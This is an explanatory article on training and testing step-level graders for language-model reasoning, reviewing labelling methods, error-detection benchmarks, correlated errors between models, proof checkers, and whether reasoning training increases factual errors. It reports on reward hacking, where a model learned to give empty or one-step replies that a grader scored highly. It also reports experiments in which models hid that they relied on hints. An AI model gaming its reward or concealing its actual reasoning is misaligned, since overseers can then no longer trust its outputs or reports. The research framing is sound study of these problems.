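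Wang and colleagues and Luo and colleagues found that their automatic labels beat OpenAI's human ones, but they counted how often the grader picked a solution with the right final answer, which is close to what a completion label predicts. The Qwen team instead tested whether graders could find where the reasoning went wrong. Wang and colleagues also point out that their dataset was four times as large as OpenAI's, and that its solutions resembled those their grader had to judge. Completion labels may therefore be good enough for choosing answers but poor evidence about individual steps.

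Combining the two automatic methods can remove some bad labels. Alibaba trained its own reward models on examples where completions and a judge agreed, but this costs as much as both methods together (the last row of the table). *SCAN* (2025) instead treats completion labels as noisy data and tries to make them usable. Developers with a fixed budget may also do better to label a wider range of problems than to label more steps, since *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* found that variety mattered more than the number of step labels.

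A judge can label steps without a known final answer. But if it doesn't know the librarian's starting date, it can only guess whether the date given is right, and a grader trained on its labels will learn those guesses.

### Methods from 2026

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train step graders with neither step labels nor known answers. The method inserts a plus or minus sign after each step of a solution and uses the probability that a language model assigns to each sign. Suppose the probability of a plus is 0.9 after step 1, 0.3 after step 2 and 0.8 after step 3. A first error at step 2 then scores 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, while no error scores 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 0.22, so the method selects the first error at step 2 over no error.

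Scoring one solution at a time proved unreliable, so the team placed several in a row and scored them jointly. The earlier solutions and their signs then serve as examples for the later ones. But the joint score could become very high if every solution had its supposed error at the same step, wherever the real errors were. The team added a correction for this and trained a reward model to find the error positions with the highest joint scores.

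The resulting grader found errors better than the same language model did when it judged each solution separately. It was also about as useful as graders trained with labels. When it chose among eight answers to each problem, its average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 60.1%, while nine supervised graders scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. Always choosing a correct answer when one existed would have given 69.1%. The scores are so close that they suggest this test isn't sensitive enough to show which labels are best.

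Gadetsky and colleagues also used the new grader as the only reward in reinforcement learning and compared it with one trained on OpenAI's human labels. With one 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, training on the human-labelled grader collapsed within 50 rounds because the model had learned to exploit the grader. Training on the unsupervised grader ran to the end with no sign of exploitation. With a more general 7-billion-parameter model, both graders eventually failed. The team does not fully understand the difference, but the mathematics model's results show that more accurate labels don't always produce a better training reward.

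The language model's probabilities measure how well a statement fits what the model absorbed during pretraining. Gadetsky and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence about which award Albert Einstein won, in which year and for what. The probabilities will favor the correct details about Einstein, but they contain no information about the true date in a similar sentence about an obscure librarian. The method therefore removes the cost of labels without adding any facts.

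#### Learning to check steps from verdicts on answers

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* describes TIPS, a method that needs known final answers but no step labels to train a grader. The grader reads a solution, writes a critique, marks each step as valid or invalid and predicts whether the final answer is right. It earns a reward of 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. The step marks don't directly affect the reward. Training is still expected to favour careful checking, because critiques that check the steps carefully should reach a correct verdict more often.

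Training raised the grader's F1 score for finding errors by 13.9 points when the grader wrote a critique, but by only 0.7 points when it output its marks alone. The results come from ProcessBench, a test in which a grader must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the grader's accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions, so a grader can't score well by rejecting everything. The table gives the average over four sets of problems.

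| Source of the training signal | Base model | F1 before training | F1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's human step labels | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | not given | 56.5 |
| Math-Shepherd's completion labels | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | not given | 28.9 |
| A language model's probabilities (Gadetsky and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 37.2 | 48.4 |
| Verdicts on 3,200 final answers (TIPS) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 60.3 | 85.2 |

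The first two rows share a base model, so they support the Qwen team's finding that human labels are better than completion labels at locating errors. Part of TIPS's lead comes from its newer base model, which outscored the human-labelled grader even without special training. But its gain of about 25 points required no human labelling of steps. Large general models can also judge steps well without special training, with GPT-5.4-Instruct scoring 79.4 and Claude 4.7 Opus 79.3. In mathematics, machines can now find errors better than the graders trained on OpenAI's labels.

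The researchers also give a theoretical argument for why TIPS works. They prove that the critique must contain at least this much information about which steps are valid:

difficulty − verdict error − leftover uncertainty

All three quantities are in bits. The difficulty is the uncertainty about the verdict before the grader writes its critique, which is at most 1 bit for a yes-or-no verdict. The verdict error is the uncertainty due to wrong verdicts, about 0.47 bits if 10% are wrong. The leftover uncertainty is what remains unknown about the final answer once the valid steps are known. If that is 0.1 bits and the difficulty is 1, the critique must contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.1 = 0.43 bits about the steps. Naming the first wrong step out of ten, or saying that there is none, can take about 3.5 bits. The theorem therefore explains why training encourages some checking but can't guarantee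 that the grader finds the right step.

Two annotators with doctoral-level training tested this on 60 solutions, using a version of the grader built on a different base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which reached an F1 of 77.7. The grader correctly located the first error in 47 solutions and also explained it correctly in 38 of those. Some models learn to give correct verdicts without careful checking. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, verdicts kept improving during training, while the ability to locate errors peaked early and then declined.

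A harmless false statement is a problem for TIPS too. A grader would lose its reward if it rejected a solution with the right total because of the librarian's invented date. The method also helped less on tasks in which software agents look things up or use tools. According to the researchers, these attempts often fail because evidence or actions are missing, not because one step is clearly wrong. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, two of the three graders improved by only 0.8 points and the third got worse by 3.2.

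#### Errors made to order

A third approach is to create the mistakes deliberately. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, start with a chain of formal logic in which a program has verified every step. They corrupt one step, for instance by applying a rule backwards. From "all librarians are members" and "Ben is a member", the corrupted chain might conclude that Ben is a librarian. The program checks that this conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps, then works out the later steps as if it did. Finally, Chi and Wang translate both chains into ordinary language. Nobody has to search for the first error because its position is known from the start.

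With these examples, a Llama model choosing among eight answers to logic problems raised its average score from 0.528 to 0.591, and a Qwen model went from 0.567 to 0.615. With the best alternative graders, the models scored 0.575 and 0.610, so the advantage was small. The skill transferred poorly to mathematics. The Llama grader's F1 on ProcessBench rose from 4.1 to 19.2 with 20,000 examples, far below the score of every trained grader in the table above.

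Of the methods described here, this one comes closest to catching the librarian's date, because it treats a step as valid only if it follows from the given facts. The date doesn't follow from the passage about the library, so a grader that had fully learned this rule would reject it, but it would also reject the true date for the same reason. Chi and Wang note that their method suits subjects with an explicit logical form and their templates may not cover the errors models make in open-ended reasoning.

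### What a grader costs to run

Besides paying for labels, developers must pay for computing each time a grader judges a solution. OpenAI's reward model needed little computing because it read the whole solution once and scored each step without writing any text. Graders that write critiques are more accurate but use more of it. The TIPS grader wrote about 1,800 tokens per solution, roughly three times the 625-token average length of the solutions in the labelling estimate above. At that rate, grading the 1,860 attempts that OpenAI's generator made at each problem would take about 3.4 million tokens per problem.

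Annotation can add only a modest amount of time to reinforcement learning. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports times for training a small model on simulated household tasks while a second model annotated its failed attempts. Each training update took 340 to 420 seconds, compared with 270 to 400 for a method without these annotations. Generating the attempts took about three quarters of the time. An annotator with 8 billion parameters, running on a single Nvidia H100 processor, could handle 61 to 109 of the long annotation requests a minute. The number of requests per update also fell from about 116 to 14 as the small model failed less often. These timings come from shared machines, and an earlier run took 1,259 seconds per update when the outside annotation service was congested.

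Training a grader without labels also takes little compute. Gadetsky and colleagues needed about 5.5 hours on eight processors, compared with 4.25 hours for a grader trained on human labels. The extra time, about ten processor-hours, is small compared with the thousands of hours of human work that the labels would probably have taken.

### What would settle the cost question

The cost of step labels is no longer a strong objection to process supervision for mathematics with known answers. It may still be one for factual writing, because the cheap labeling methods rely on a known final answer, a model's existing knowledge or a formal proof, and none of these can be used to check whether an unfamiliar date or citation is true.

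A useful study would have human experts, a judge model and each suitable automatic method label the same answers, then train the same base model on each set of labels. The Qwen team did this for completions and a judge model, but its human labels came from a different set of solutions. The study should include answers to medical and legal questions, some containing false statements that don't affect the conclusion. The researchers would need to report wages, hours and computing costs, including the costs of running the grader and renewing its labels as the model changes.

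They should then compare the cost per false statement caught and the number of true statements wrongly rejected. Cost per label is misleading, since a method can produce millions of cheap labels that all mark the librarian's invented date as correct. If experts caught many more harmless falsehoods than a judge did, their higher wages might be worth paying. But if they caught them only by looking each one up, the money would be better spent on giving the grader access to the same sources.

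## How well a grader can tell a true step from a false one

Cheap labels are of little use if the grader trained on them misjudges steps. A grader can accept a false step or reject a true one, and a test has to measure both kinds of mistake. Until late 2024, the usual test was whether a grader could pick a solution with the right final answer, which shows little about either kind.

### Finding wrong steps in mathematics

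*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests graders directly on 3,400 solutions, written by twelve open models, to problems ranging from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for the first wrong step in each solution. Three annotators judged every solution, and if they disagreed, the team added up to two more until three agreed. The annotators hesitated so often over the harder problems that the team gave them reference solutions, but it still discarded about 30% of the solutions. The benchmark therefore leaves out many cases on which experts disagree, so ordinary solutions are probably harder to grade than the scores suggest.

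The labels also showed that checking only the final answer would miss some wrong steps. Among solutions with the right final answer, the share containing a wrong step was 3.5% on grade-school problems, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four sets. These figures are for models from 2024, and current models may make fewer such errors on the same problems.

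In the first round of tests, o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, had an average F1 score of 87.9, and GPT-4o scored 61.9. The reward models scored between 26.6 and 56.5, and the one trained on OpenAI's human labels did best. General models have since improved a lot. When *LSR-Ben* let newer models reason before judging, GPT-5.5 scored 80.1 and Gemini-3.8-flash 84.4. The best trained grader in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* reached 85.2, but o1-mini's score from 2024 is still the highest in that comparison, for reasons that aren't clear. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the labels may be wrong, especially for olympiad problems, so even a perfect grader might score below 100.

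A grader with a high F1 score can still fail to locate many errors. On Omni-MATH, o1-mini recognised 91.7% of the correct solutions but located the first error in only 74.8% of the flawed ones.

ProcessBench tests only whether graders can find the first mistake. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* to test whether graders notice particular kinds of mistake. They took fully correct solutions from OpenAI's labelled dataset and had GPT-4o rewrite them to include a chosen error, such as a contradiction between steps or a missing condition. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the problems and approved over 92% of the changes.

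A PRMBench score is the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising wrong steps and one for recognising right ones. For wrong steps, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged steps that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong steps that the grader flags). People scored 83.8 and random guessing scored 50.0. The best models, o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Thinking, both scored 68.8, although o1-mini was tested on only a sample of 394 problems. The benchmark also counts redundant steps as errors, even if they are true, so the overall score does not only measure how well a grader spots falsehoods. On statements that contradict established facts, o1-mini scored 74.5 and people scored 84.8.

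Two of the trained reward models accepted about 95% of right steps but caught only about 17% of wrong ones. Testing how well a grader chooses among answers does not reveal this weakness. Song and colleagues had seven reward models each pick the best of eight answers to mathematics problems. The models' average accuracies all fell between 72.7% and 75.1%, while their PRMBench scores ranged from 47.0 to 65.5. The two measures had almost no rank correlation (−0.05). Math-Shepherd had the lowest PRMBench score of the seven and the second-highest accuracy at picking answers.

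By November 2026, *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) had raised the PRMBench score to 74.6. Its grader reads the steps after the one it is judging as well as those before it, which helps when the model later corrects itself. In one test, the grader put the first error in the wrong place in 37.6% of solutions without the later steps and in 15.7% with them.

Part of the grader's improvement may come from overlap between its training data and the test. Zhang and colleagues trained it partly on hard examples from OpenAI's dataset, which is also the source of PRMBench's problems. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) excludes graders trained on that dataset from its PRMBench comparison for this reason. Scores also vary between papers. Zhang and colleagues list Gemini 2.0 Thinking at 70.3, 1.5 points above the original result, so small differences mean little.

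### Science, logic and medicine

Graders do much worse outside mathematics. *LSR-Ben* contains 3,595 solutions to problems in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. Three annotators looked for the first wrong step in each solution, and the researchers used the same scoring as in ProcessBench. The table gives the F1 scores of several graders on LSR-Ben and ProcessBench. The general models reasoned before judging.

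| Grader | Mathematics (ProcessBench) | Science and logic (LSR-Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 84.4 | 64.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.0 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (reward model) | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| VersaPRM (reward model trained on other subjects too) | 51.5 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM800K-7B (trained on OpenAI's labels) | 56.5 | 18.7 |

The researchers also sorted the errors by type. They call a step that contradicts the question a "factual error" and one that relies on false outside knowledge a "knowledge-based error". The invented date for the librarian in the earlier example would be closest to the second type. The four best reward models failed to detect an average of 67.2% of knowledge-based errors, compared with 50.5% of logical errors. VersaPRM missed 69.6% of knowledge-based errors despite its broader training.

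Without extended reasoning, the four best general models overlooked only 28.9% of knowledge-based errors, but in another 23.8% of these solutions they objected to an earlier step that was correct. They found the right step in about 47% of the solutions, compared with about 19% for the reward models. GPT-5.5 overlooked the fewest errors (15.5%), but it objected to a correct earlier step in 34.3% of the solutions. A developer who uses such a grader for factual work will therefore reject many true statements along with the false ones.

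*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether graders can detect invented facts. It pairs 6,500 correct chains of medical reasoning with altered versions that contain errors, and 86 physicians reviewed the material. One altered chain cites a blood test result for a substance called AFP that does not appear in the case description. Several later steps rely on this invented result, but the chain still ends in the correct diagnosis, a type of tumour called an immature teratoma.

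The best general model, GPT-5.4, scored 75.4 on PRMBench's scale. An 8-billion-parameter model that the team trained on similar examples scored 86.6. It accepted 95.2% of the right steps in the altered chains and caught 75.7% of the wrong ones. Its catch rate varied widely by type of error, from 97.5% for altered numbers to 67.2% for steps in which a false medical claim had replaced a true one and 53.4% for errors caused by a missing prerequisite. The best mathematics grader caught only 31.7% of wrong steps in medicine.

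These results suggest that training a grader on the right subject helps a lot. But Zheng, Wang and colleagues created the errors deliberately, and errors that models make on their own may be harder to notice. The grader was also of limited use for choosing answers. When it alone picked the best of 64 answers, it did worse than a majority vote in five of six tests. Weighting the votes by its scores improved accuracy in all six, by 0.24 to 1.10 percentage points.

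### What gets through

A grader's effect on a whole answer depends on its two error rates and on how often the model makes mistakes. Suppose 5% of a model's steps are false, and the grader accepts 10% of the false steps and 95% of the true ones. Of 10,000 steps, 500 are false and 9,500 are true. The grader accepts 50 of the false steps and 9,025 of the true ones, so about 0.55% of the accepted steps are false.

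Now suppose that an answer has 20 steps, that errors are independent, and that the model rewrites each rejected step until the grader accepts it. The chance that the finished answer contains at least one false step is

1 − (1 − 0.0055)²⁰ ≈ 10.5%

If each step has a 5% chance of being false, a 20-step answer produced without a grader has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of containing a falsehood. The grader lowers that chance to one in ten. If the grader could only accept or reject finished answers, it would accept only 36% of entirely true ones, since it would have to accept all 20 steps.

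The grader in this example is better than most real ones. The table repeats the calculation with rates from PRMBench and MedPRMBench, still assuming that 5% of the model's steps are false.

| Grader | False steps caught | True steps accepted | False share of accepted steps | 20-step answers with a false step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 5.0% | 64% |
| ReasonEval-7B (mathematics) | 21.2% | 95.5% | 4.2% | 57% |
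| Gemini 2.0 Thinking (mathematics) | 49.8% | 89.0% | 2.9% | 44% |
| GPT-4o (mathematics) | 58.2% | 82.9% | 2.6% | 41% |
| Trained medical grader (medicine) | 75.7% | 95.2% | 1.3% | 23% |
| The example above | 90% | 95% | 0.55% | 10.5% |

Real errors are not independent, so these percentages are only a guide. The medical grader, for example, rejected 4.8% of the correct steps in the altered chains. If it rejected correct steps at random at that rate, about a third of the entirely correct chains, which have around eight steps each, would contain a false alarm. Only 2.0% did. So most false alarms must occur in chains that also contain an error, perhaps because a correct step looks doubtful when it follows a wrong one.

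In that case the dependence helps the grader, but it does harm when the grader and the model share gaps in knowledge. Suppose the 10% of false steps that the grader accepts all concern facts missing from the text both trained on. An answer about a well-known subject may then contain no undetected errors, while an answer about an obscure person contains several. The average number of undetected errors per answer is unchanged, but they reach the users who are least able to spot them.

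Adding a second grader doesn't solve this problem if it misses the same errors as the first. With two independent graders, the false share of accepted steps in the example would drop from 0.55% to about 0.06%. If the second grader accepts exactly the same false steps as the first, the share stays just under 0.6%.

### How often models share errors

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured this overlap. They had pairs of language models judge the same true and false claims, using 15 open models from five families. The chance that both models accept a given false claim is

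p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, independent errors would make both accept only 0.5%. If the better model's errors were all shared, the figure would be 5%. The average correlation between the models' written verdicts was 0.25, which in this example would give about 2.1%, or four times as many shared errors as independence predicts.

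*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated between models that share a developer or a base model, so a grader from a different developer may be safer. But the correlation is also higher between more accurate models, which suggests that shared errors may become a bigger problem as models improve.

Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families helped very little. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy mattered more than its family. The models judged fixed claims, and the researchers note that errors may be more correlated when one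 model judges text written by another, as a step grader does.

Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the truth. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, both are wrong about one of the claims. Depending on the data, such contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written verdicts, after a correction for their tendency to accept claims. The rest were consistent mistakes. For example, a grader that wrongly treats 1911 as the year the librarian started will reject every other year, so its verdicts about her start date will never contradict each other.

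### Training hard against an imperfect grader

The 10% acceptance rate in the worked example applies to the false steps that the model makes before training. If training then rewards the model for satisfying the grader, the model learns to avoid the false steps that the grader rejects, but not those it accepts. In the extreme case, the grader accepts every false step that remains, so its acceptance rate for false steps rises from 10% to 100% even though the grader hasn't changed.

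Training can also lead the model to produce text unlike anything the grader learned from. The grader's score can then keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. It is a more general form of the reward hacking that led DeepSeek to avoid learned graders in its reasoning training.

Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, is an extreme case. Both graders tested by Gadetsky and colleagues eventually failed with it. When the human-labelled grader was the only source of reward, the model's replies suddenly became much shorter around the 30th of 532 planned rounds. Asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, the model now produced an empty or nearly empty reply, and the grader gave such replies high scores. The training method scored each reply roughly by its worst step, which presumably favoured replies with no steps that could be wrong.

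The grader trained without labels failed later, at around the 100th round, and in a different way. The model wrote one sensible step, explaining that the equation has two cases, and then stopped. The step was true but didn't answer the question. Rewarding correct final answers on a tenth of the problems did not reliably prevent the failures with either grader. A model can also raise its score by padding an answer with empty but correct steps.

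Empty replies are easy to notice. A model that learned to write convincing false dates would be more dangerous, because its replies would look normal and their scores would stay high. Developers who train on step scores therefore need to check a sample of answers using a method that does not affect the reward.

### Proof checkers

A formal proof checker avoids most of these problems. In the proof language Lean, a small program checks every inference against a fixed set of logical rules. Unless the checker has a bug, it accepts no invalid steps, whether the proof has 20 steps or 20,000. The result doesn't depend on how convincing a step looks, and the checker can't share the model's gaps in knowledge.

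The Lean proofs that DeepSeek-V4 produced in 2026 had to pass a formal proof checker, so a mathematician can tell whether the formal conclusion follows without trusting the model or reading the proof.

But the checker only establishes that the proof proves the formal statement, not that the statement means what somebody intended. Suppose a user wants to verify the size of the imaginary library and accidentally enters 15 new books a year instead of 150. Lean will accept a proof that the library ended with 4,300 books, because 4,000 plus 20 times 15 is 4,300, even though that is the wrong answer to the user's question.

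Other mismatches are harder to see. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0. If a formal statement uses natural numbers to describe a debt, a valid proof could show that someone who has 3 pounds and owes 5 ends up with nothing, when they are actually 2 pounds short. Someone who understands both the question and the formal language has to check that the statement matches the question. The statement is usually much shorter than the proof, so this takes less work than checking every step, but the checker can still make a mistake.

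Factual claims enter a proof as assumptions. If a user of the proof checker Lean assumes that the librarian started in 1911 and worked until the library closed in 1931, Lean will accept the conclusion that she worked there for 20 years, even if she really started in 1913. A proof checker can therefore eliminate logical errors in work that people can formalise, but it can't verify the factual assumptions.

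### Whether the written steps produce the answer

Even a perfect grader can check only what the model writes. Grading steps improves an answer most directly if the model uses those steps to reach it, but Anthropic researchers found that models often may not. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

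The Anthropic team then used reinforcement learning to reward models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to follow the hints on more than 99% of the questions, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Some instead wrote long justifications for the wrong answer. A good step grader might catch the false claims in such a justification. But when the hint points to the right answer, every written step could be true, and the grader would find no error even though the model had relied on the hint.

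These experiments used models from early 2025 and hints planted by the researchers, so the percentages don't show how often ordinary reasoning is misleading. But the 2026 experiments by Yu and colleagues point in the same direction without using hints. In those experiments, training on final answers often weakened the influence of the written reasoning.

Removing a false date from a model's written reasoning helps anyone who reads or copies that reasoning, even if the model didn't use it to reach its answer. In that case, though, correcting the written steps may leave a wrong answer unchanged. Models also increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves a step grader with fewer steps to check.

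## Whether training models to reason lowers or raises factual errors

Process supervision improves reasoning, at least in mathematics, so its effect on factual errors depends partly on whether models that reason better make fewer of them. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have in effect tested this on a large scale by training models to reason at length before answering. This training has mostly rewarded correct final answers in mathematics and programming. In 2025, two leading developers reported what looked like opposite effects on factual errors.

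### More claims, true and false

The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, April 2025), a safety report on two new reasoning models, compared them with o1 on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. On PersonQA, o3 gave false answers twice as often as o1, and o4-mini three times as often.

| Model | SimpleQA, right | SimpleQA, false | PersonQA, right | PersonQA, false | PersonQA, neither |
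|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 44% | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 49% | 51% | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 36% | 48% | 16% |

The figures in the last column are correct only if both rates are shares of all questions, as their sums suggest. If they are, o1 gave neither a right nor a false answer to 37% of the PersonQA questions, compared with 8% for o3. OpenAI similarly explains that o3 made more claims overall, and therefore more accurate claims and more false ones.

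Answering more often may not explain the whole increase in errors. Of the questions each model answered, o1 got about 25% wrong and o3 about 36%. Either o3 was less reliable on the questions o1 also answered, or the questions o1 skipped were harder. The published figures don't show which, and OpenAI called for more research. It had expected o4-mini to do badly because smaller models know fewer facts.

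All three are reasoning models, so the comparison can't show whether training a model to reason makes it less factual. DeepSeek made a more relevant comparison and reported that R1 did better on SimpleQA after this training. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran their own test in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* and found the same: 28.5% of R1's answers were correct, compared with 23.8% of DeepSeek-V3's.

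The two companies' findings can be reconciled. The R1 figures measure right answers, and by that measure o3 also improved on o1. A model that answers more questions can give both more right answers and more false ones.

### Training pipelines

Yao and colleagues compared 12 reasoning models with counterparts that do not reason at length, usually the models they had been trained from. They tested the models on SimpleQA and the easier trivia set TriviaQA, and had a language model judge the answers. They grouped the reasoning models by how they were trained. Some had first learned to imitate long worked reasoning and then gone through reinforcement learning, as R1 did. Others had gone through only one of these stages.

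| Training | Pairs | Change in SimpleQA accuracy (points) | Change in TriviaQA accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| Imitation only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

All four models with both training stages improved on both tests, while most of the others got worse on at least one. The worst case was MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, which had only reinforcement learning and fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA. These results are more mixed than some later accounts suggest. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites the study among those "consistently finding that reasoning models exhibit higher rates of hallucination".

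The number of training stages may not explain the difference. The models came from different developers, who used different data, rewards and starting points. R1 was also trained to handle general requests, unlike a model trained only on mathematics. Yao and colleagues compared Qwen3-32B, unlike the other models, with itself with reasoning switched off. They acknowledge that they trained none of the models themselves and that a stricter study would control the data and the amount of training.

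They also looked for two behaviours in the wrong answers. The first, which they call flaw repetition, is repeating the same faulty reasoning in different words. Asked for a line of dialogue from *House of the Dragon*, DeepMath-Zero repeated variants of one false quotation until it reached its length limit, and never gave an answer. The second is think-answer mismatch, where the answer contradicts the reasoning. One model concluded in its reasoning that Freddie Keppard founded the jazz group the Red Hot Peppers, but gave Fred Hager as its answer. A step grader might catch the repetition, but it would miss a mismatch if it graded only the reasoning.

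| Model | Training | Wrong answers with flaw repetition | Wrong answers with a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Both stages | 5.6–5.8% | 1.0% |
| DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 14.7–17.8% | 4.3–4.6% |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B | Imitation only | 9.7–17.9% | 1.0–1.7% |

Both behaviours were more common in DeepMath-Zero than in the model with both stages, but they appeared in less than a quarter of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers, so most factual errors must have had other causes. Some of the drop in accuracy may also come from missing answers rather than false ones, since a model that repeats itself until it reaches its length limit gives no final answer.

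Yao and colleagues also measured calibration. They asked each question ten times and used the share of replies that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for the GLM model trained with both stages. It grew by 0.042 for DeepMath-Zero and by 0.015 and 0.073 for two models trained only by imitation. This suggests that some reasoning training makes repeated agreement a less reliable sign that an answer is correct.

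Their further claim, that these models internally lose information about their own uncertainty, has weaker support. The evidence comes from probes that predict whether a model's answer will be right, but nine of the ten probe accuracies listed are identical to the models' own TriviaQA scores, so the table probably contains the wrong numbers.

### Scores below chance

In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) report a much clearer decline. They compared six reasoning models with six ordinary ones on three tests. TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed to lead models into repeating common falsehoods, and HalluQA has 450 questions in Chinese. In HaluEval-QA, the model chooses the correct one of two answers to each of 10,000 questions. The table shows three of their pairs, along with OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, which were not among the twelve models. Higher scores are better.

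| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 45.2 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 | 38.4 | 32.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 6.9 | 11.6 | 3.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 | 36.7 | 12.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 8.8 | 14.6 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 62.6 | 53.1 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 62.4 | 70.2 | 56.0 |

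R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3 on all three tests, but o1 did better than GPT-4o, so reasoning training doesn't always lower these scores. Four of the six reasoning models were distilled, meaning they learned to imitate R1's reasoning without large-scale reinforcement learning of their own. Their results therefore provide little direct evidence about final-answer rewards.

The lowest HaluEval-QA scores probably don't measure false belief. Random guessing would score about 50%, and with 10,000 questions, luck would rarely move that by more than a point. The distilled Qwen model scored 11.6%. If it had really picked the false answer 88% of the time, it would have been very good at telling true answers from false ones, and reversing its choices would have made it the best model in the table.

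More likely, the scoring program couldn't use many of the replies. The instructions told models to put only the final answer between special markers, which a small model could easily get wrong after a long chain of thought. If the usable replies were no better than guesses, only about 23% of all replies were usable. The two ordinary models of similar size also scored below 50%, so the problem was probably not limited to reasoning models. Li and Ng don't report how many replies were unusable, so this explanation is an inference. R1's score of 51.8% is close enough to chance that unusable replies may have lowered it too.

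They also examined 200 HaluEval-QA questions that DeepSeek-V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not. Faulty reasoning was the most common cause of R1's errors, followed by correct reasoning with a wrong final answer. In a third group, R1 reached the right answer but kept reasoning and ended with a wrong one. The sample contained only cases where R1 did worse, so it shows how reasoning can go wrong but not how often reasoning corrected an error.

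### What the reward theorems explain

Li and Ng blame final-answer rewards, and use three theorems to explain why. The first concerns the noise in training updates. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and a right answer produces an update of size 1 while a wrong one produces none. The variance of the update is

p(1 − p)

They describe this variance as extremely high when p is small, but by the formula it falls from 0.25 when p is 50% to about 0.01 when p is 1%. The noise grows only relative to the average update. The standard deviation equals the average when p is 50% and is about ten times the average when p is 1%. Training on hard questions is therefore slow and erratic, but the calculation gives no reason to expect the model to state more falsehoods.

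The second theorem is that training must keep the model's entropy high, meaning its answers stay varied, and that this raises the risk of hallucination. The proof assumes that the model gives every untried answer some minimum probability, which immediately implies varied answers. But the reward does not require that minimum, because a model that always gives the same right answer earns the maximum reward. Varied answers are also not necessarily false.

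According to the third theorem, a model that is completely certain of a wrong answer learns nothing, just as R1-Zero learned nothing from a question when all 16 of its answers were wrong. This explains why training might leave an existing error in place, but not why errors would become more common. As a remedy, Li and Ng propose checking each sentence of the reasoning against evidence during training.

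### False facts in rewarded reasoning

A later experiment better explains how final-answer rewards could add errors. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) used final-answer rewards to train six open models on TriviaQA and on questions about articles and stories the models had already been trained on. They looked for false statements in reasoning that had led to a right answer. In their example, a model correctly names Mount Everest after briefly placing it in Arizona. Training rewards the entire text, including the mistake.

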